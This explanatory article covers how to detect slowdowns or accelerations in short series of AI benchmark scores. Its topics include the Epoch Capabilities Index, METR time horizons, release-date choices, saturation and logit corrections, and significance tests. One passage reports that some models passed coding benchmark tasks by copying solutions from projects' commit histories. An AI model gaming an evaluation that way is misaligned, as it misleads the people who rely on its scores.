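# Detecting trend breaks in short yearly series of AI benchmark scores

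## What a trend break is and how a yearly series is built

A trend break is a lasting increase or decrease in the rate of progress. People who forecast AI progress look for trend breaks in benchmark scores, which they arrange by date. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Because the questions stay the same, scores from successive AI models give a rough measure of how fast the technology is improving. When one year brings a smaller gain than the last, progress may have slowed for good, or the small gain may have come from chance, from a release that slipped by a few weeks, or from a pause that will soon end.

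Forecasters often have to make such judgements from only four to eight yearly values, and a single benchmark rarely supplies even that many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years before it saturates, meaning that scores cluster near the maximum and the test no longer tells models apart. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for a hard American mathematics competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 was scoring 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a harder set of problems that still left room for higher scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a test separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Two models that both score 0%, or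 both score 100%, look the same however much their abilities differ.

### Two measures that outlast a single test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score only has meaning relative to other scores. Epoch intends a ten-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so steady progress should appear as a straight line, and a bend should mean that progress sped up or slowed down.

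METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a measure with more natural units. It estimates how long each task in a set takes skilled people, has models attempt the same tasks, and calculates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have doubled repeatedly, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time makes a straight line and a trend break is a change in the doubling time.

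The two measures are loosely related. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI has since fitted a rate of 14 points a year to the record-setting models from September 2024 onwards. At the launch conversion, that would mean a doubling about every four months, though the conversion may no longer hold.

### Four patterns that begin the same way

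Most of the series that forecasters argue about are frontier series, which give the best score that any released model has reached by each date. If such a series has been rising by 12 points a year and then rises by 7 the next year, four different histories could explain the smaller gain.

| What happened | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Points below the old line after year 6 |
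|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | 12 | 12 | 7 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Level shift | 12 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Lull | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Trend break | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

A fluctuation is a departure from the trend caused by noise or release timing, while the underlying rate of progress stays the same. In the table, a strong model's release slipped from December to January, and the next year's gain made up the difference. In a level shift, the series moves up or down once and then continues at its old slope from the new level. A stricter marking rule could cause this without any change in the models. In a lull, the underlying rate falls but later recovers. In a trend break, the rate changes and stays at its new value.

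The four rows are identical through year 3, so no statistical method can tell them apart at that point. The fluctuation and the level shift can be identified in year 4, but the lull and the trend break do not differ until year 5, and would differ even later if the lull were longer. A one-year lull and a downward level shift both produce 12, 12, 7, 12, so yearly figures can never distinguish them. Real series also contain noise, which these rows leave out.

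The same distinctions in symbols: let S(t) be 0 before some date T and 1 from then on, and write the score as

y(t) = a + b·t + c·S(t) + d·(t − T)·S(t) + e(t).

Here b is the slope before the break, c is the shift in level, d is the change in slope, and e(t) is noise. In a lasting slowdown d stays negative, while in a lull it is negative for a while and then returns to zero.

### How fifteen days reverse a verdict

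Epoch AI's ECI table of July 2026 covers three complete years since GPT-4. GPT-4 held the record at the end of 2023, with a score of 125.8. At the end of 2024 the record was 142.7, held by o1, OpenAI's first full "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). At the end of 2025 it was 154.7, held by GPT-5.2 Pro. The yearly gains are 16.9 and 12.0 points, so a forecaster with only these numbers would report that progress had slowed by more than a quarter.

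But o1 came out on 17 December 2024. If OpenAI had held it until New Year's Day, the 2024 record would have been the 136.6 scored by the smaller o1-mini, and the gains would have been 10.7 and 18.2. The slowdown would have become a large acceleration without any model being better or worse.

The change between two successive gains equals the last record, minus twice the middle record, plus the first. Replacing 142.74 with 136.56 lowers the middle record by 6.2 points and so raises the change by 12.4, from −4.9 to +7.4. Every value between the first and last counts twice in this way, so one awkward date can decide the result in a short series.

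The same three numbers have a second distortion, because the 125.8 used for December 2023 was by then nine months old. On actual release dates, the 16.9 points between GPT-4 and o1 took 21 months, or 9.6 points a year, while the 12.0 points between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro took just under twelve months, or 12.2 a year. So the slowdown disappears even without moving any release. Three points are too few to prove an acceleration, but this calculation does show that the year-end figures are no evidence of a slowdown.

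### Year-end record, yearly average or every release

The obvious way to get one value a year is to take the record on 31 December, and other rules that are just as defensible give different series. The table below applies several of these rules to the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, which lists the record-setting models with their release dates. The scores differ slightly from the July ones because Epoch re-estimates the index as data come in.

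| Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record on 31 December | 126.2 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| The same, with o1 fifteen days later | 126.2 | 136.6 | 155.1 | 10.5 | 18.4 |
| Record on 30 September | 126.2 | 136.6 | 150.0 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Record on 30 June | 126.2 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Average of the record over the year | 126.2 | 130.9 | 147.7 | 4.7 | 16.7 |

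Only the first row contains a slowdown. (The gains come from unrounded scores, and the 2023 average starts at GPT-4's release.)

The yearly average weights each record by the number of days it stood, so it is far less sensitive to a single date. Moving o1 into January changes the 2024 average by a quarter of a point. But the average takes longer to show a change in trend fully. Suppose the slope drops from 14 to 7 points a year on 1 January. The year-end gain for that year is 7, which shows the full drop. The yearly average rises by 10.5, halfway between the old and new rates, because the previous year's average still reflects the old slope. The full drop appears in the averages a year later, which is a long delay for a forecaster with only six values.

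The third option is to keep every record with its exact date and fit a line through all of them, as Epoch does. The September edition has 18 records between March 2023 and June 2026: one in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. Using one value a year reduces them to three complete years and a partial one. The main loss is timing, both how the records are spaced and when within a year the pace changed. In 2024, for example, the record rose by less than four points up to the end of June and by nearly 13 in the second half, which a yearly figure doesn't show. The 18 records are not fully independent, because some come from closely related models (o3 and o3-pro, for example) and Epoch estimates all the scores together, which links their errors. Still, there is little reason to discard the dates when the source supplies them.

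Measurement error is large enough to matter under any of these rules. The 90% interval for GPT-4 in the September edition runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a width of 9.3 points, while the two year-end gains differ by four points.

### Records only, or all main releases

A frontier series is a running maximum. The record at time t, R(t), is the highest score among all models released up to t. It can never fall, but stays level most of the time and jumps when a better model is released, so the chart looks like a staircase.

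The flat steps vary in length. GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days, by Epoch AI's count, o1 for 98 and o1-mini for 96, while the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. A long step doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed, because it often follows a model that scored above the trend. At its release, o1 was about 1.6 points above the straight line that Epoch AI later fitted to the records of the reasoning era. By the end of March 2025, it was 2.4 points below the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, then landed within half a point of the line, so the rate of progress need not have changed during those three months.

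Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. On 1 September the record still stood, almost three points below the trend line and close to the lower edge of the band in which Epoch expected the next record to fall. A reader could have taken this for a stall before Lee reported scores of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend line for September runs from about 165 to 166, so GPT-6 Astra's score puts the record roughly back on it. The comparison is rough because Lee's figures come from a later estimate that also rates an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about a point higher.

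In a series of record scores, a method that detects accelerations quickly may well be slow to detect slowdowns. An acceleration can appear in a single day, when one model scores far above the trend line, but a slowdown appears as a lack of new records, which means little until enough time has passed. If the rate had halved from 14 to 7 points a year at the start of September 2026, the new path would have taken about half a year to fall below the lower edge of Epoch's band.

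Record scores also tend to be partly luck, because each score is an estimate and a model whose score came out too high is more likely to take the top spot. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In the September edition, Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which may be only noise, since their intervals were seven and nine points wide.

A yearly series can also average every release. This series can fall as well as rise, so it shows a run of weak models, but it is also affected by the mix of releases, which changes from year to year. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, scored 145.2, and three days later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. A year with more small models will have a lower average even if the best models improve at the usual rate. The usual remedy is to include only main releases, such as the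 strongest general model from each developer on a list fixed in advance.

Such a series is most useful alongside the records. The record did not change in the summer of 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came within a point and a half of it, so other models were catching up. A slowdown would have been more plausible if the scores of the main releases had flattened too.

### Release date or test date

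A yearly series depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch AI's July table has two date columns, one for the version of the model and one for the first publication. The two dates are twelve days apart for o1 but four months apart for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released in the version listed on 16 April 2025. Under the announcement date, o3's score of 147.1 becomes the 2024 record and the yearly gains become 21.3 and 7.6, which looks like a collapse. But the score belongs to the April version, so using the December date credits 2024 with a result that had not yet been measured, on a model that was not yet available.

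Errors of this kind get into published data too. One edition from Epoch AI dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024. The September edition lists two versions of the model, with 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for a September update. The single entry seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date, so a frontier series built from it would show a record in May that did not exist. Even the release date of a single version can vary between editions. Three editions give 25 March, 31 March and 9 April for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

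The best default date for a score is the day the tested version became available to users. The test date is a poor substitute because evaluators may test a model weeks after its release, or years after, when they go back to older models to compare them on a new benchmark. A series based on test dates therefore mixes AI progress with the evaluators' work schedule.

Test dates still matter for the newest year, because some of its models may not have been tested yet. In the edition that misdates Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 2025 record is Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0, and there is no score for GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out that December and later took the record. This omission lowers the 2025 value by only about a point. But missing results can only lower the latest value, so they tend to produce false slowdowns at the end of the series, where forecasters are looking for real ones.

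### When the test itself changes

The values in a yearly series should all measure the same thing, which is hard to maintain over several years. Benchmark owners correct faulty questions or replace whole sets of them. Evaluators change the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. The compute budget (how much processing a model may use on each question) has also grown. Any of these changes can move scores up or down on a single date, which appears on the chart as a level shift. A budget that rises every year can also change the slope.

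The reasoning budget has a large effect on scores. In an earlier edition of the ECI, which scored each setting of a model separately, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.1 when it answered directly and 142.5 when it could first generate up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Its score on the competition mathematics papers rose from 36% to 78%. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap between these two settings of the same model equals nearly four months of progress. A series can follow the best score at any budget, which includes progress from larger budgets per question, or the best score at a fixed budget, which excludes it. Either is legitimate, but switching between them partway through a series will look like a change in AI.

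An index such as the ECI has a version of this problem, because each new benchmark or model can shift the old scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven newly added benchmarks that feed into the index, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a change to the statistical method. Between July and September 2026, the record holder changed without a new release. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the first edition and trailed it by 0.8 in the second.

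Mixing editions can distort a series more than these small movements suggest. In the edition that scored settings separately, o1's best result is 140.8. Placing that number between the July values for 2023 and 2025 makes the yearly gains 15.0 and 13.9. Most of the apparent slowdown disappears, this time because the values were copied from different editions.

When a test has changed and the old results still matter, the usual fix is to run some of the same models on both versions and shift one part of the series by the average difference in their scores. This adjustment is more reliable with more shared models. If each score has a random error of σ, the adjustment has an error of about σ·√(2/k) for k shared models. With σ at 2 points, the error is 2.8 points for one shared model, which is enough to create or hide a level shift, and 1 point for eight. A constant shift also assumes that a point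 means the same all along the scale, which isn't true for percentages close to 0 or 100.

### A checklist for building the series

1. Save one dated edition of the source table and take every value from it.
2. Decide which models count as releases before calculating any gains, and date each one by the day its tested version became available.
3. Keep every record with its exact date. Derive yearly values last, and only if something requires them.
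4. Calculate the yearly series both as year-end records and as time-weighted averages, then repeat the year-end version with cut-offs in June and September.
5. Find every record set within a month of a cut-off, move it to the other side, and recalculate. If the verdict changes sign, treat the difference as a possible fluctuation.
6. Plot the main releases underneath the records, and compare the current flat step with earlier ones before calling it a slowdown.
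7. Mark the latest year as provisional, and list the released models that still have no score.
8. Note each change of question set, harness or compute budget on the chart. Join the two sides only through models tested on both, and otherwise start a new series.

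## Correcting for benchmarks that are nearly solved

A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so yearly gains shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the models are improving. Suppose the best model solves half the questions on a test, and ability then rises by the same amount every year. The yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Yearly gains fall from 23 points to 3, which looks like a slowdown even though the rate of progress did not change.

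The "same amount" in this example is one logit. The logit of a score p, written as a share between 0 and 1, is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50% has a logit of 0. A score of 73% has a logit of 1, or about 2.7 right answers for each wrong one, and each further logit multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. Near 100%, the change is easier to see in the errors. A model that moves from 95% to 98% makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

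Converting the five scores to logits gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a straight line. Anyone looking for a bend in a yearly series of percentages needs to do this conversion first, and it takes one spreadsheet formula. The conversion assumes that a good enough model could score 100%.

### What a few faulty questions do

Many tests contain questions on which correct answers are marked wrong, because the answer key is wrong or the marking program rejects valid solutions. If 7% of the questions have this fault, a model that answers every question correctly scores 93%, which is the test's ceiling. The table below shows the scores that the same steady progress would produce on such a test, then corrects them under three assumptions about the ceiling.

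| Year | Ability in logits | Score if all questions are sound | Score if 7% are faulty | Corrected gain, ceiling taken as 100% | Ceiling taken as 93% | Ceiling taken as 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 46.5% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 68.0% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 81.9% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 88.6% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 91.3% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

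If the ceiling is left at 100%, the corrected gains still fall by two thirds. This may be worse than no correction, because a forecaster who has already adjusted for saturation is more likely to believe the remaining slowdown is real. The formula should instead use the true ceiling c, giving ln(p/(c − p)). With c = 0.93, the gains are steady again.

A ceiling set too low causes the opposite error. If the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 92%, one point below the true value, the last gain comes out at 1.65, an apparent acceleration large enough to hide a real slowdown. Estimating the ceiling from the same few scores doesn't help, because a low ceiling and a real slowdown both flatten a series.

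The error is much smaller in the middle of the range. When the observed score is 68%, ignoring the 7% of faulty questions lowers the apparent rate of progress by 16%. At 82% it lowers the rate by a third, and at 91% by about four fifths. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can still use the middle of a series, but should give the last few points little weight.

### Guessing floors and long flat starts

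Scores also bend at the bottom of the range. As Epoch AI notes, random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options earns about 25%. Suppose a model starts three logits below the midpoint of such a test and improves by one logit a year. Its scores are 29%, 34%, 45%, 63% and 80%, and the ordinary logit formula gives yearly gains of 0.25, 0.47, 0.70 and 0.86. This time steady progress looks like an acceleration. A formula that allows for both a guessing floor g and a ceiling c is

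ability = ln((p − g)/(c − p)).

Very hard tests have a similar problem even when guessing earns nothing. In an earlier edition of its index, Epoch AI rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 and o1-mini, released three months later, at 136.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on the competition mathematics papers and o1-mini scored 47%, but both scored 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, rated at 150, then scored 25% on FrontierMath. A forecaster who followed only FrontierMath would have recorded no progress in the summer of 2024 and a sudden burst afterwards. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was uninformative because it was too easy. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4 scored 91% and 92% on it, although their index scores were almost six points apart.

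Converting scores to logits straightens a slow start in principle, but a score of zero has no logit. Statisticians often solve this by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one, which makes the logit for k right answers out of n equal to ln((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). On a 43-question test, a zero then becomes −4.5. That value depends only on the number of questions, so a far weaker model would get the same one. Several zeros in a row therefore contain almost no information about the rate of progress, and a trend line should not start from them.

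### How the error grows near the ceiling

Even when the ceiling is known, high scores are imprecise once converted to logits. The standard error of a logit is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score as a proportion. With 43 questions, the standard error is about 0.3 logits at a score of 50% and 0.7 at 95%. On the percentage scale, it falls from 7.6 points to 3.3, so a chart of raw scores gives a false impression of precision at the top.

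The difference arises because each additional right answer adds more logits when a benchmark is nearly solved. On a 43-question benchmark, going from 21 right answers to 22 adds 0.09 logits, while going from 41 to 42 adds 0.72. One lucky answer near the top can therefore raise the score by most of a year's progress in the example above.

This makes a real slowdown hard to see. Suppose scores on a 43-question test rise from 73% to 88% in one year, then stay at 88% the next. The change between the two yearly gains is −1 logit, with a standard error of about 1.1, so even a complete halt would be within the noise. This somewhat overstates the error, because the models answer the same questions and part of the error cancels. A test would need about 226 questions to be as precise in logits at 95% as a 43-question test is at 50%.

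### Faults in well-known tests

A fault rate of 7% is modest by recent standards. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two repairs made in January 2026 to this research-level part of FrontierMath. The first fixed an error in the grading program for a problem that only models from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 families had solved. The second corrected a problem statement. Epoch AI then reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Weaker models would probably have failed both problems anyway, so the faults mainly lowered the newest models' scores. Faults in hard questions can therefore create a false slowdown, because they lower the end of a series more than its beginning.

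Larger corrections followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so the published scores rest on 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 percentage points.

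OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, in which automated tests check the model's code. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected code that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description had not requested.

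Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. If no model could pass any of them and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. According to Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling*, OpenAI noted an apparent slowdown, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That gain could reflect slow or fast progress, depending on the ceiling. It is 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 logits, more than three times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%.

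The 83.6% figure is doubtful too, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty question. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the test material (contamination). A model that has memorized the original programmer's fix can reproduce the exact detail that an overly narrow test requires.

Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% can give a ceiling that is much too low, as it does for SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, which suggests a ceiling of 70%. But frontier pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass a third of the broken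 ones to reach 80%.

There are at least two ways a model can pass a coding task without properly solving it. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests with too little coverage, which can let wrong solutions through. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the saved record of past changes to the code).

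Only faults that cause correct answers to be marked wrong lower the ceiling, while those that let wrong answers pass act more like a guessing floor. Published audits rarely make it possible to separate the two cleanly, so it makes sense to calculate the gains twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once with every fault of the first kind subtracted. If the slowdown appears in only one of these calculations, the series is not enough to establish it.

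### Running out of long tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum value, but its task suite does have a longest task. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls off with length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the function that turns a logit back into a share. The curve crosses 50% where t equals h. Locating that point requires tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model often fails.

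METR has few long tasks, and for many of the longest it has estimated the human time rather than measured it. The shortage became obvious with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

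The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom. That is a gap of 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, because there are too few failures on long tasks to set a tight upper limit. As a test saturates, a horizon estimate becomes less precise rather than visibly flattening as a percentage score does. The final point on METR's chart would therefore be weak evidence about a slowdown, whether it was disappointing or impressive.

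### Stitching tests together

Instead of correcting one saturated test, forecasters can move to harder tests as the old ones fill up. The difficulty is that a logit on one test need not equal a logit on another. The ECI deals with this through a method from item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho and colleagues wrote the relationship as

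score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D), which is the same correction as before, with a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

Two models with no test in common can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. For example, an older model takes only an easy test and scores 50%, and a newer model takes only a hard test and scores 50%. The third model scores 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is one logit above the easy test's difficulty and two logits below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore three logits harder, and the newer model is three logits more capable than the older one.

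The comparison depends entirely on the model that took both tests. If each test had 43 questions, the error in that model's two scores alone would give the gap a standard error of nearly 0.6 logits. More shared models reduce this error, so overlap between tests matters as much as the number of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than one in five of the possible pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

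The slopes must be estimated in the same fit because tests differ widely in the range of ability they can measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. If models gain 14 points a year, their scores stay in that useful range for two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the underlying trade-off. Questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive over a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

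The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two have no error bars, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them.

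Epoch AI's index also has some protection against saturation. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. The fit treats scores of exactly 0% and 100% as 0.1% and 99.9%, and lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks. The four-score minimum could make progress appear to slow. If a new model scored below 90% on fewer than four benchmarks, it would have no rating until somebody tested it on harder ones, and the frontier series would stay flat in the meantime.

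### What stitching assumes

The equation assumes that scores on each benchmark can range from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faulty questions can keep a score below 100% and that guessing can keep it above zero, but their basic fit ignores both effects. They also think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Most models score close to zero on these tests, where the curve is flat and scores give little information about how far away the midpoint is. A new test's estimated difficulty is therefore provisional until some models start to solve it, and later revisions can also change the models' scores.

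Another assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image-based geography test, while Gemini models did the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (acting on a task over many steps), and older question-answering tests. Progress could slow on one of these axes and speed up on another without a bend in the single index. The split is harder to estimate, though. Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates at which AI reaches human levels by a few months to several years.

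The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated average rate of progress only modestly. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, the median rate was 0.54 of their capability units a year, against 0.55 with all benchmarks included, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether the benchmarks whose results large AI companies publish inflate the scores. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on these benchmarks than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. Neither check rules out a false bend at a particular date, which could still arise if the mix of benchmarks changed around that time.

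### The dispute over the vertical scale

A bend in the ECI indicates a change in the rate of progress only if a point means the same at 150 as at 130. The benchmark scores cannot confirm this, because one could stretch the upper half of the scale and redraw each benchmark's curve to match, leaving the predicted scores and the order of the models unchanged. A series that was straight before would then bend upwards. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve rules out the stretched scale, but that assumption is partly a convention.

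Ho and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two fit about equally well. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%. On a single benchmark, the choice between them can determine whether progress appears to slow. For example, the series 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 is steady progress under the S-curve but a sharp slowdown under the straight line. The choice matters less in a stitched index, as long as the best models score in the mid-range on enough of the tests, because the S-curve is nearly straight there.

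Time horizons have the same ambiguity. Suppose a one-hour horizon doubles every four months for a year, reaching 8 hours, then every eight months for another year, reaching 22.6 hours. Progress has slowed by half on a logarithmic axis, but the yearly gain in hours has roughly doubled, from 7 to nearly 15, and both charts are correct. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage week-long tasks may care about the doubling time, while someone who values each extra hour equally would see no slowdown.

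Epoch AI's *FAQ* concedes part of the objection, warning that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It claims only that relative changes in a trend's slope are meaningful. But the stretching argument also applies to relative changes in slope, so this claim needs support from outside the index.

Independent measures can help show whether a bend is real. A bend caused only by the way one scale is built would not necessarily appear at the same date in a measure built differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures for this reason. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, so the scores and that logarithm are at least close to linearly related.

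The agreement is stronger evidence if the measures are independent. Test makers write questions that distinguish between current models, and around 2024 many of them turned to multi-step reasoning, mathematics and code, where the new reasoning models were strongest. If the newer tests also had steeper slopes, and the fitted curves did not fully correct for them, several measures could show a break at the same time without any change in the underlying rate of progress. Epoch AI acknowledges a related limitation, that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and would like to add measures from outside programming and mathematics.

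A claimed slowdown is more credible if it appears in two measures that use different tasks and different scales, and if the best models still score in the middle of the range on both. Stretching the vertical axis does not change facts that depend only on the order and dates of scores, such as how long the current record has stood and how many months the second-best developer took to match it.

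## Testing for a change of slope with few yearly points

If a score rose by about 15 points a year and then by only 7, its growth may have slowed, or it may have had one bad year. Statisticians tell the two apart by comparing the shortfall with the usual variation between years, or noise. They have to assume something about how the noise behaves, and in a short series that assumption can determine the result.

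### Whether a bad year wears off

One common assumption is that the trend is a fixed straight line and each score lands a random distance above or below it:

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t).

The errors e(t) are independent, so a bad year has no effect on the next one. The next score should be near the line again, which makes the gain after a bad year larger than usual.

The main alternative is a random walk with drift:

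y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

In a random walk, each score is the previous score plus an average gain μ and a random shock n(t). The series does not recover from a bad shock, but continues at the same average rate from a lower level. Each year's shock therefore shifts the level slightly, whereas shocks around a fixed line cause only temporary fluctuations.

Suppose four yearly gains average 15 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the next two gains are both 9. On the fixed-line assumption, the latest score is 12 points below the line. Each gain contains the errors of two scores, so a standard deviation of 3 for the gains implies about 2.1 for the errors. After allowing for uncertainty about the line, a shortfall this large would occur by chance 2% of the time. Under a random walk, the two gains are separate shortfalls of 6 points each, and the chance is just over 5%. A forecaster using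 the customary 5% cutoff would therefore report a slowdown under the fixed-line assumption but not under a random walk.

When a single bad year is followed by normal gains, the level of the series has changed but its slope has not. Under a random walk, the bad year is one shock. A forecaster who assumes a fixed line, however, will see several scores in a row below it and may wrongly conclude that the slope has changed.

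Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared these assumptions using the costs of 53 improving technologies, from transistors to solar panels. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs from earlier ones, and measured the errors. The random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods. Their series typically had 15 or 20 values, and most were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two kinds of noise, so six values are certainly too few.

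Benchmark scores probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. A lucky test result affects only one model's score, while a real technical advance carries over to later models. The random walk is the more cautious default because it requires stronger evidence before a run of low scores counts as a slowdown.

### Comparing a new gain with earlier ones

Under a random walk, the simplest test needs only the yearly gains. Take m earlier gains with an average of ḡ and a standard deviation of s. If nothing has changed, the new gain varies around the true average with variance σ², and ḡ varies around the same value with variance σ²/m. The difference between them has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/m). The true σ is unknown, so the test uses s instead and takes its cutoff from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in s. The new gain is unusually low if it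 falls below ḡ by more than

t·s·√(1 + 1/m).

With four earlier gains, the critical t value for a one-sided 5% test is 2.353. If those gains average 15 points with a standard deviation (s) of 3 points, the next gain must fall short of the average by more than 2.353 × 3 × 1.118, or 7.9 points, to count as a significant slowdown. It would have to be below 7.1 points, less than half the average.

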